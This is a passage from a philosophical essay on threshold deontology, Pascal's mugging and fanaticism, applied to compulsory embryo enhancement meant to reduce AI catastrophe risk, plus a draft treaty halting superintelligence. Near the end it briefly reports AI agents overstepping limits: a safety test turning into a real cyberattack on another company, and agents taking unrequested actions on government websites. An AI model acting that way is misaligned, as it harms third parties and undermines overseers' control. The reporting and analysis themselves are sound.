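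Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, wants deontologists to borrow from decision theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. He rejects the usual defence of this method, that it produces good results in the long run, since deontologists do not think such results justify wronging someone today. But the values in the formula only measure how strongly our reasons support an outcome, and the description of an outcome can include who did what to whom. A deontologist can therefore count killing an innocent person as far worse than failing to save one. Tenenbaum reports that Lazar treats passing such a calculation as sufficient for an act to be permissible, but not necessary. Huemer also multiplies by probability in his own solution. If the certainty of wronging someone is a reason of weight *W* against an act, a probability *p* of wronging someone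 is a reason of weight *p* × *W*.

Tenenbaum thinks multiplying is a mistake. In his view, moral rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and risk changes which kind of act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different acts, and different rules govern them. A parent may take a child white-water rafting but may not hold a baby out of a high window to give it fresh air, and we can know this without knowing which is more likely to kill the child.

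He accepts the result that Huemer finds paradoxical. Suppose an office worker brings a dog to work, and an unidentified colleague has an allergy that would be set off only by being stuck in a lift with the dog. Taking the dog in the lift occasionally is fine. If the worker becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, the small risks add up to a serious one, and the daily habit is wrong even though each ride would be acceptable by itself.

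He seems right about the lift, and the same reasoning applies to policies on reproduction. A clinic that edits one embryo with a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious damage takes a small risk. A state that orders a million such edits exposes each child to the same risk, but it knows that it will damage about a thousand of them, so it is doing something that the clinic is not.

### Three rules for an uncertain benefit

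Compulsory enhancement has the structure of the hijacking case, since the infringement is certain and the benefit is in doubt. Take a threshold of 1,000 lives and the illustrative programme described earlier, which had about a 1-in-500 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. A threshold deontologist could apply any of three rules:

- **Multiply.** The constraint gives way if the number of lives at stake, multiplied by the chance of saving them, exceeds the threshold.
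- **Probable catastrophe.** It gives way only if a catastrophe above the threshold is more likely than not to happen otherwise.
- **Probable prevention.** It gives way only if the act is more likely than not to prevent such a catastrophe.

| Case | Multiply | Probable catastrophe | Probable prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plane is 90% likely to hit a tower with 5,000 people in it, and shooting would stop it | Passes (4,500 expected lives) | Passes | Passes |
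| An asteroid is 10% likely to kill everyone, and a known method would deflect it | Passes (800 million) | Fails | Fails |
| Enhancement has a 1-in-500 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe | Passes (16 million) | Fails at every survey median | Fails |

Requiring that the catastrophe be probable is the least satisfactory rule, because it depends only on the baseline risk and not on how much an action would reduce that risk. It would also forbid committing even a minor wrong to deflect the asteroid.

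Requiring that an act would probably prevent the catastrophe is closer to how people think about emergencies. Someone who says that we may torture one person to save a city imagines that the torture will save the city. Tenenbaum's account of action supplies a rationale for this requirement. A person who buys a lottery ticket cannot win intentionally and can only act in the hope of winning. An official with a 1-in-500 chance of preventing a catastrophe is in much the same position. Even if the official may wrong one person to save thousands, it does not obviously follow that the official may wrong one person in the faint hope of saving them.

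The asteroid case shows that this rule needs to be changed. Deflection has only a 10% chance of making a difference, because the asteroid will probably miss. It makes more sense to judge a measure by how likely it is to work if the catastrophe is coming. That probability is 100% for deflection but still only about 1 in 470 for the enhancement programme. In the model behind that figure, AGI arrives before year 50 in 92% of possible histories, and the programme prevents the resulting catastrophe in about 0.2% of all histories.

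Even the repaired rule has awkward consequences. If five hundred independent measures each have a 1-in-500 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, so the rule permits the whole package but forbids each measure on its own. Lazar describes an argument by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne that an extra percentage point of probability should matter equally whether it raises the chance from 10% to 11% or from 90% to 91%. Under this rule, the point that takes the chance past 50% matters more than all the others. The rule would also forbid killing one person for a 40% chance of saving all eight billion, which few threshold deontologists would refuse to do.

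A threshold below one half therefore seems reasonable, and like the standard of evidence, it could vary with how serious the wrong is. A 1-in-500 chance would still be a poor basis for forcing a medical procedure on someone.

### Why multiplying makes constraints idle

With eight billion lives at stake, any chance better than 1 in 8 million of preventing catastrophe passes a threshold of 1,000 expected lives. Even if AGI has a 25% chance of arriving each year, the programme's chance of making the difference is about 1 in 2.8 million, which is worth some 2,900 expected lives. Almost any measure with a plausible link to AI would pass, including measures with opposite aims. An official who thinks compulsory enhancement has a net one-in-a-million chance of preventing catastrophe would be permitted to impose it, and so would a colleague who thinks enhanced people have a net one-in-a-million chance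 of causing catastrophe be permitted to destroy couples' embryos to prevent such births. Nobody can estimate such small effects well enough to know which official is right. Constraints are supposed to protect people from officials who are confident in their calculations, but a constraint with this threshold would restrain neither official.

One could accept this and say that extinction is that bad. If shooting down a plane were certain to save 16 million people, most threshold deontologists would allow it, and decision theory treats a 1-in-500 chance of saving eight billion as equally good. But the cases differ for the person the state wrongs. Officials could tell her what her sacrifice would achieve if the rescue were certain, whereas with a 1-in-500 chance of success, there is a 499-in-500 chance that it would achieve nothing.

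Raising the threshold in proportion to the number of people wronged somewhat limits how many people the state could justify wronging. If it has to save 1,000 lives for each person, saving 16 million expected lives would justify wronging 16,000 people, too few for a national programme. But 1,000 was the threshold for killing, and if ten lives were enough to justify forcing one woman through IVF, the same 16 million would justify forcing 1.6 million women.

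**Comparing claims one at a time** is a more promising reply. On some views of fairness, a doctor should save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches, because no one with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as the dying person's. The philosopher Emma Curran applies this idea to efforts to prevent distant catastrophes. Such efforts usually improve each person's prospects only slightly, so each person has only a weak claim to them, however many people there are.

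For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1-in-500 chance of losing them is equivalent to losing 29 days. A passenger who faces certain death has a far stronger claim than anyone who stands to lose 29 days, so Curran's approach would rule out killing for the sake of the programme. The approach gives less protection against compulsory IVF. Weeks of injections and an operation are not clearly worse than losing a month of life, although being made to carry the child as well probably is. Many of these views also let the number of people count once the claims are roughly comparable, in which case the claims of eight billion people would easily prevail.

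The result depends on how dangerous AI is. If the programme's chance of preventing catastrophe falls to 1 in 10,000, the figure for an adviser who put the danger at 5%, each person's stake shrinks to about a day and a half of expected life. At 1 in 130,000, it is under three hours. The delay weakens the claims further, because the programme would bring no benefit for 40 years, so a 60-year-old has almost nothing to gain.

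Comparing individual claims goes wrong in the virus case because a tiny risk to each person can add up to a near-certain death. Extinction, by contrast, would kill everyone together, so each person's risk is the same as the overall risk, and if extinction became likely, every individual would have a strong claim. For this danger, the approach therefore gives constraints some force while the chance of rescue is small and lets them yield as that chance grows. The rule about probable prevention was meant to have roughly this effect, but it has a sudden jump at 50%.

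**Capping the stakes** means refusing to count any catastrophe as worse than some fixed number of deaths. With a 1-in-500 chance, the cap would have to be below 500,000 deaths to keep the expected number under the threshold. That would treat killing everyone as no worse than destroying one medium-sized city, which is not credible. For a measure with a 1-in-50 chance, the cap would have to be below 50,000. Ignoring very small probabilities, which the next section considers, would not help either, because hardly anyone would call a 1-in-500 risk of death negligible.

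A milder version would limit how much the stakes can grow as people add future generations to the total. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many such totals are far too high. One well-known model assumes ten billion people for a million years, which makes 100 trillion lives of a century each. With a 1-in-500 chance and 1,000 lives for each person wronged, that future would justify wronging 200 million people. But humanity would face other dangers in every later century. If the total risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, Thorstad's formula gives an average of only about four more centuries, and the 200 million falls to 80,000. The number would rise again if humanity could expect to be much safer after this century.

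Corrections of this kind affect how many people the state may wrong, but they do not restore the constraint, because the people alive today are enough to pass the threshold without counting future people.

### High stakes without a serious constraint

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions people face today, what matters most is the effect on the far future. They know that many readers are not consequentialists, so in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) they offer what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument, which runs roughly as follows:

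1. When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is modest, one ought to choose an option close to the best available.
2. The most important decisions that people face today are of this kind.
3. So in those decisions people ought to choose an option close to the best.

The argument suits a donor choosing between charities. Thorstad cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved in expectation. Looking for asteroids wrongs nobody, so a deontologist can accept that the stakes should decide the donor's choice.

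Compulsory IVF falls outside the first premise because it involves a serious constraint. Extending the premise to cover it would require the further claim that high stakes remove even serious constraints, including when the measure will almost certainly fail. Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not depend on that claim, and threshold deontology supports it only if one multiplies the stakes by the probability that the measure will succeed.

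The argument could still support paying for voluntary enhancement if the complaints about inequality and state endorsement are not serious constraints. Enhancement would then have to be close to the best use of the money, compared with safety research and efforts to slow AI down, which could start reducing the danger much sooner.

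## Pascal's mugging: small probabilities of vast stakes

Multiplying stakes by probabilities can lead to strange decisions even when nobody's rights are involved. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers Blaise Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, the mugger will bring him a much larger sum the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. At those odds Pascal would get back 20 livres on average, but he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres, so he lowers his estimate.

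The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers happiness instead of money. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and would use them to keep whatever promise he made. He values his 10 livres at one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would therefore let him break even, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is

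1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days.

He can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

Pascal gives up his wallet because he believes that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and that the mugger is equally likely to keep his word however much he promises. When the mugger offered money, Pascal thought larger promises were less likely to be kept. If his estimate of that likelihood had kept falling at least as fast as the promises grew, no offer would have been worth the wallet.

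Pascal's decision is an example of fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defines this as the view that, however small the chance of success and however large the certain good, a gamble is better than the certain good if its finite prize is large enough. Suppose $2,000 could either buy bed nets that are certain to save one life or pay for research with one chance in 10^100 of making a vast number of blissful lives possible. A fanatic would pay for the research if the number of lives were large enough. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also states a version for disasters, which recommends significant sacrifices to lower the chance of an extreme harm very slightly.

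The AI argument is not fanatical in this sense if it counts only people now alive. There are about eight billion of them, so a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving them all is worth less than one life, and the number at stake cannot be raised. Counting future generations removes this limit. Thorstad quotes a later paper by Bostrom, which estimates that the Earth could support another 10^16 human lives and concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad considers this misleading because those lives would be spread over a billion years. Unless the risk of extinction stays below about two in a million per century, humanity has less than a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long.

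### The danger and the difference one makes

People who worry about AI are often told that they are falling for a Pascal's mugging. They often reply that the danger is far from tiny, and they are right about the baseline risk. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, considers a homeowner whose two advisers disagree about the yearly chance of a fire. One puts it at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, and the owner gives the first a 60% chance of being right. The combined chance is about 1 in 2,200. Insurance that would pay an extra $500,000 is then worth $230 a year, so the owner should buy it for $200. A 5% risk of an AI catastrophe, spread over 75 years, is about 1 in 1,500 a year, which is higher than the risk of this fire. The superforecasters' 0.4% is about 1 in 19,000 a year, which is lower than the fire risk but still far higher than the probabilities in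 a Pascal's mugging.

But an insurer pays whenever the house burns down. The illustrative enhancement programme would prevent only one in 470 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the insurer paid claims at that rate, the policy would be worth 49 cents a year.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that a gamble is Pascalian when one's own act has a minute chance of making the difference, however likely the disaster is. If a stranger offers to prevent an AI catastrophe by magic in return for a wallet, a 25% chance of catastrophe is no reason to hand it over. A commenter under Thornley's post replied that people who cite the high baseline are usually discussing what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Regulating AI companies may do so, but whether enhancement would reduce the risk is in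 dispute.

A high baseline risk can even make each percentage point of risk reduction less valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If that risk is 20%, removing one percentage point this century adds a twentieth of a century of human life in expectation. If it is 2%, the same reduction adds half a century, because humanity could expect to last much longer. The model does not fit the view that solving alignment would make humanity permanently safe.

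A national programme with a 1 in 500 chance of success would not be Pascalian, since that is about four times the chance of the house fire. One couple's choice is different. Suppose the programme needs 10,000 enhanced children and each contributes equally to its chance of success.

| Chance that AGI kills everyone if nobody has solved alignment | Chance that the programme prevents it | One child's share | Expected lives saved per child |
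|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 million | 1,600 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 million | 390 |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 77 |
| 0.4% | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 6 |

Anyone who simply maximizes expected value would put heavy pressure on the couple, because on even the lowest estimate, six lives are at stake for one pregnancy. The figures would be a hundred times smaller if the programme needed a million children, and a child who gained six IQ points from embryo selection would contribute far less than one with an IQ of 175. But if the Earth could support another 10^16 lives, a 1-in-5-million chance of saving them is worth two billion lives. That calculation looks much like the mugger's. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the resemblance explicit with a mugger who wants a free pint of beer. He claims no magic, but relies on realistic, tiny chances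 that everyday acts will affect humanity's future.

### Ignoring very small chances

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed counting very small probabilities as zero. He was thinking about what became known as the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

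Bradley Monton defends a rule like Bernoulli's in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). The usual defence of maximizing expected value is that it works out well in the long run. Monton replies that people live only once, and not for long enough to expect their long shots to succeed. Nicholas Smith argues that real people cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero has to allow a small margin of error above zero.

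Wilkinson answers both. If every rule needs a margin, then so does the rule about margins, and repeating the argument would eventually let people ignore everything. Monton may be right about someone's private choices, but how well the world goes depends on countless people's gambles, some of which will succeed. This second reply is less reassuring about extinction, because humanity cannot average its own result with anybody else's. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a case in which the reply fails even across many planets. Satan goes from world to world offering a gamble with a tiny chance of creating an unimaginable number of happy planets, but which almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. Everyone who maximizes expected value accepts, and the universe almost certainly ends up without joy.

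One problem with ignoring small chances is that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, compares two commanders who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If it did, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 or 101 people inside, and the chance of hitting each is 0.2%. A rule that lets commanders ignore chances below 0.3% would permit Doris to fire but not Boris. A clinic could likewise justify ignoring a 1-in-1,000 risk of damaging a child by listing the risk to each organ separately.

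The rule also treats all the chances it ignores alike. Someone who ignores any chance below one in a million has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk of killing somebody to a one-in-two-million risk, or to care whether an accident that unlikely would kill one person or everyone.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a version that avoids the trouble with Doris by ranking all the outcomes and disregarding only the very worst and the very best, up to a fixed total probability at each end. Doris could no longer ignore both buildings, because her chance of killing at least 99 people is 0.4%. But Beckstead and Thomas think any such rule has a deeper problem. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one that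 gives a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer, and dies that night.

There are three possible responses. One can accept the whole series, which is fanaticism. One can refuse some swap however much larger the prize becomes, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or one can deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Ignoring small chances is one form of timidity, and capping how valuable outcomes can be is another. But with a cap, helping hundreds of millions of very poor people might count for little because things had already gone very well in distant galaxies. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small chances leads back to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences.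 Kosonen adds that people who follow such rules may be open to a money pump, a series of choices that leaves them certainly worse off.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) treats all this as a reason to decide without formal decision theory when the values are huge, as people did for most of history. That is sensible advice for Pascal, but it is less helpful to a government, which needs some way of comparing a 1-in-500 chance with a 1-in-130,000 one.

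### Seatbelts, votes and asteroids

People act on very small chances all the time. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023), Gregory Lewis notes that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours and that almost none of these failures ends in a fatal crash. Pilots still rehearse for them, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Someone who votes in an electorate of tens of millions may have less than one chance in a million of deciding the result. Astronomers watch for asteroids large enough to destroy civilization, though the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place when the probability is one in a million or higher. The probability for the national programme would meet that threshold on all three advisers' estimates, while the probability for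 one child would be below it.

Greaves and MacAskill use seatbelts to make a similar point in their case for longtermism. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it is not fanatical to wear a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that a seatbelt takes almost no effort to wear, so the example cannot show that a large sacrifice would be reasonable at the same odds. The essay also argues that drivers should consider the habit as a whole. The risk on any one mile is about 1 in 500 million, but over a lifetime of driving it adds up to about 1 in 100.

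A state that runs the whole programme can reason like the driver, because it decides about all 10,000 children. A couple cannot reason this way and should use the figure for one child, because that is all they are deciding about. As a commenter on the essay observes, people who skip the seatbelt today may talk themselves into skipping it again, but they have much less influence over humanity's strategy.

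The probabilities in these ordinary cases are also well measured, or at least rest on good models. A commenter on Lewis's essay argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction could justify a new asteroid survey if extensive observations supported the number. On this view, a probability is Pascalian when people have more or less made it up, so that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The larger the claimed benefit, the more sceptical one should be of such a number, as Pascal was when promised 20,000 livres. Lewis agrees that weak evidence matters but would rather lower the estimate to allow for it and then act on the result.

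The programme's 1 in 500 estimate rests on invented inputs, but it is much better grounded than the mugger's claim to have magic powers, because people can investigate whether stem-cell eggs work or how soon AGI might arrive. It is much worse grounded than the failure rate of a jet engine. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still justify a cheap precaution, but an error that large is more serious if the precaution might cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

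### The child who causes the catastrophe

In his wager, Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because the reward would be infinite if God existed. The many-gods objection is that other gods might exist too. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes a hypothetical God of Atheism who hides to test people's scepticism and punishes believers forever. Since each god has some chance of existing, belief and disbelief both carry a chance of infinite punishment, and the wager no longer gives a reason to choose one over the other.

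The argument for enhancement faces a similar objection. If one exceptionally clever child might save the world by solving alignment, another might end it by discovering the missing idea needed to build AGI. The second possibility is no more speculative than the first, and both depend on one person being able to make the decisive difference.

If the stakes were infinite, neither of two opposite stories could outweigh the other, because a small chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a large one. Extinction is an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter, and opposite stories cancel only if there is no more reason to believe one than the other. Rendall gives the example of climate change. Cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. But scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and there is no comparable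 evidence for the nuclear war story, so the danger from emissions counts for more.

The evidence on whether enhancement raises or lowers the danger is more evenly balanced. A child conceived today could do either, depending on what she decides to work on in about 30 years and what AI research needs by then. In a programme of 10,000 children, surveys of what the first of them were doing might eventually show which effect the programme was having, but one couple can only guess about their own child.

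The two chances are still unlikely to be exactly equal, and with stakes this large even a slight difference can decide the matter. Suppose a child has a 1-in-5-million chance of tipping the outcome, and her parents think it 51% likely that she would tip it towards safety. The net chance is 2% of 1 in 5 million, or 1 in 250 million, so having her saves 32 lives in expectation. If they revise 51% to 49%, having her loses 32 lives in expectation. No parent can judge this to within two percentage points, so whether expected value favours having her depends on an arbitrary choice of estimate.

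Rendall is more willing to act on slight differences and notes that the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider a chance of about three in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But Compton knew that only exploding the bomb carried that danger.

### Betting with someone else's rights

Suppose Pascal's wallet is empty, so he takes 10 livres from a passer-by and gives them to the mugger. Pascal calculates that this is an excellent bet. The passer-by can object even if the arithmetic is correct, because the money was not Pascal's to bet.

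The philosophers who defend fanaticism, or take it seriously, do not claim otherwise. Wilkinson asks which of two gambles is better. Beckstead and Thomas also compare the value of prospects, and say they are not committed to the view that one ought always to choose the best. A donor who accepts every argument for giving her own savings to a long shot would therefore still need a separate argument for taking her neighbour's savings.

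Barrington proposes a theory, called filtered maximization, that considers duties separately from expected value. It first scores each available act by how far it can be expected to respect duties, and discards any act that scores too low. It then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. A state that used such a filter, and counted a woman's control of her body among the duties, would discard compulsory IVF at the first stage, without weighing the small chance of saving eight billion people. It could still fund a project that was unlikely to succeed, as long as the project wronged nobody. Barrington designed the theory for absolutists. Someone who thinks that duties have thresholds would also have to explain why a remote chance of averting extinction is enough to pass one.

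The rule about ignoring small chances might harm a woman whom the state wants to compel, because officials could use it to ignore a one-in-a-million chance that the treatment would kill her. She could argue instead that exempting her would lower the programme's chance of success by only 1 in 5 million. Officials will answer that every woman could say the same, and that they have to judge the policy as a whole. People accept that answer about taxes, where each person gives up some money. To apply it to pregnancy, officials would need to show that the state may demand the use of her body, and adding more future lives to the calculation does not show that.

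## A treaty to halt superintelligence: is there a less restrictive way?

A state that wanted to demand the use of women's bodies would also have to show that no less restrictive measure could protect humanity as well. The obvious alternative is to stop building the dangerous AI. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen used to work, published a draft treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to keep everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until experts agree on how to make such a system safe, which could take decades.

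### What the treaty would ban

Engineers measure AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in person, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

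To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so hobbyists would rarely notice the rules, and anyone who hid one small cluster would make slow progress.

Limits on computing alone would not be effective for long. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP could match what a run of 10^24 FLOP does today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes training much more efficient or improves AI chips. A technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund,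 teach or publish the prohibited research.

Intelligence agencies, inspectors in data centres and whistleblowers would do much of the checking, and member states would offer the whistleblowers asylum. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organizations that might be hiding banned research. If a country inside or outside the treaty kept working towards superintelligence despite sanctions, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

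### Whose liberty it would limit

The treaty would affect researchers' daily lives more than anyone else's. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Many of them would lose the freedom to publish and to do the work they trained for. One precedent is an American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. The courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. A gentler precedent is the international centre that kept Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research after the Cold War.

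Companies could keep their large data centres but would have to let inspectors in. Everyone would give up any benefits that more capable general AI might have brought, although the treaty makes exceptions for specialized systems such as medical ones. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the surveillance, but they think letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be riskier.

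Enforcement would cause the gravest infringements of rights. The draft treaty requires states that attack a data centre to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", so some bystanders might die. This resembles shooting down a hijacked plane, except that data centre staff can leave the building if warned.

### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a law may limit a right. The law has to pass four steps in order:

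1. It has a legitimate aim.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve this aim.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no other available measure would achieve the aim as well at less cost to rights.
4. Its benefit is worth its cost to the right.

Preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim. Suitability is usually easy to show, because the law only has to help somewhat, but a government would struggle to show it if enhanced people were as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. Necessity is harder to show for reproductive enhancement, because many other measures might reduce the danger from AI.

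A German case from 1958 shows how this step works. Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy to open only if the area needed one, because it feared that pharmacists competing for customers would sell medicines carelessly. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that public health was important. But it struck the restriction down because Bavaria could protect public health by regulating how pharmacists made and sold medicines, without keeping anyone out of the profession.

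An alternative counts only if the government could realistically adopt it and it would work about as well. Otherwise every law would fail the test, since doing nothing is always less restrictive. Scher and colleagues reason similarly about their own proposal. They reject limits on computing alone as ineffective. They also considered destroying the world's AI chips, which would slow anyone who broke the treaty, but prefer to monitor the chips so that people can keep using today's AI.

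A German court might never ask whether compulsory IVF is necessary, because if it thought the policy violated a woman's dignity, it would presumably refuse to weigh it, as in the hijacking case. In other countries, the comparison with less restrictive alternatives would matter.

### Comparing the alternatives

| Measure | Likely effect on the danger | Speed | Rights affected | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
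| Treaty | Large while it holds | Months once in force, but neither the US nor China is ready to sign | Researchers' freedom to work and publish, owners' control of chips, lives near any target | Yes, apart from deaths in a strike |
| Slower development by companies | Delays of a few days to about a year | Immediate | Almost none if voluntary | Yes |
| More alignment research | Unknown | Already under way | Almost none | Yes |
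| Enhancing consenting adults | Unknown, as no method exists | Probably decades | Volunteers' health, with their consent | Perhaps not |
| Voluntary reproductive enhancement | About a 1-in-500 chance of preventing catastrophe, on the earlier illustrative numbers | 30 years or more | The child's if editing goes wrong, the woman's if others pressure or mislead her | Not for edits |
| Compulsory reproductive enhancement | Little more than the voluntary version | 30 years or more | The same, plus the woman's control of her body and the liberty to refuse | No |

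Alignment research restricts rights the least, but nobody knows whether it will succeed in time. Some people hope AI will do most of the research. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, because an AI too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one may not be under control.

Enhancing adults avoids most of the objections to enhancing children, but *FAQ* says it would be slow because adult brains have lost much of their childhood flexibility. The skull and blood-brain barrier also make it hard to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes on a large scale.

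### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies tried slowing down several times in 2026. In July a safety test at OpenAI turned into a real cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. The next month OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources to safety. A Chinese news report, *Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* (Liu, 2026), said that the pause lasted two weeks but the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Some online commenters cited by Liu were suspicious, since outsiders cannot tell a pause for safety from a training run that is going badly.

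OpenAI paused training again in September, after disclosing that its agents had taken actions on government websites that nobody had asked for. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only with additional safeguards and expected to have to pause again. It resumed on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

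On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that his company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had already called for slower AI development in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

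It may matter a lot to Anthropic's position in the race, but it does little to postpone the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effect and found a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. If applied throughout the period of rapid progress, this rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A stricter proposal would limit the share of computing power that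 companies may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year. They expect that to be too little and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as the treaty.

All these estimates come from people who favour slowing down, and most rely on the same model of AI progress. Still, pausing one activity plausibly achieves little while the rest of the work continues. Voluntary slowdowns wrong nobody, but they are too weak to replace a treaty.

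Companies also find it hard to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies signed in July, describes the competitive pressure on each company and country. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

The treaty is a long way off. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Condon quotes President Trump as saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes". Parrack, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

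A small country has no power to make the United States and China agree, so the treaty is not an available alternative for its government. The American and Chinese governments cannot make this argument, because the main obstacle is their own refusal to agree. A politician who dismisses the treaty as unrealistic should also consider whether voters would accept compulsory IVF.

### What is a pause for?

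A treaty only gives people time to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and somebody has to do that work. In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without progress towards a lasting solution to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. New ideas from AI researchers would keep undermining the pause, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few people using ordinary computers would be hard to detect. On this view, a halt and enhancement each make the other more valuable.

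We can test this with the earlier formula for the value of a rescue, keeping the 5% yearly chance of AGI and assuming, as in the most pessimistic version of Benson-Tilsen's plan, that only enhanced people can solve alignment. The illustrative programme has an even chance of making them ready in year 40 instead of year 50, and in either case the remaining steps have a combined 7.5% chance of success. The table gives the resulting risk reduction in percentage points.

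| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0 | 0.19 |
| A 20-year halt | 1.03 | 1.57 |

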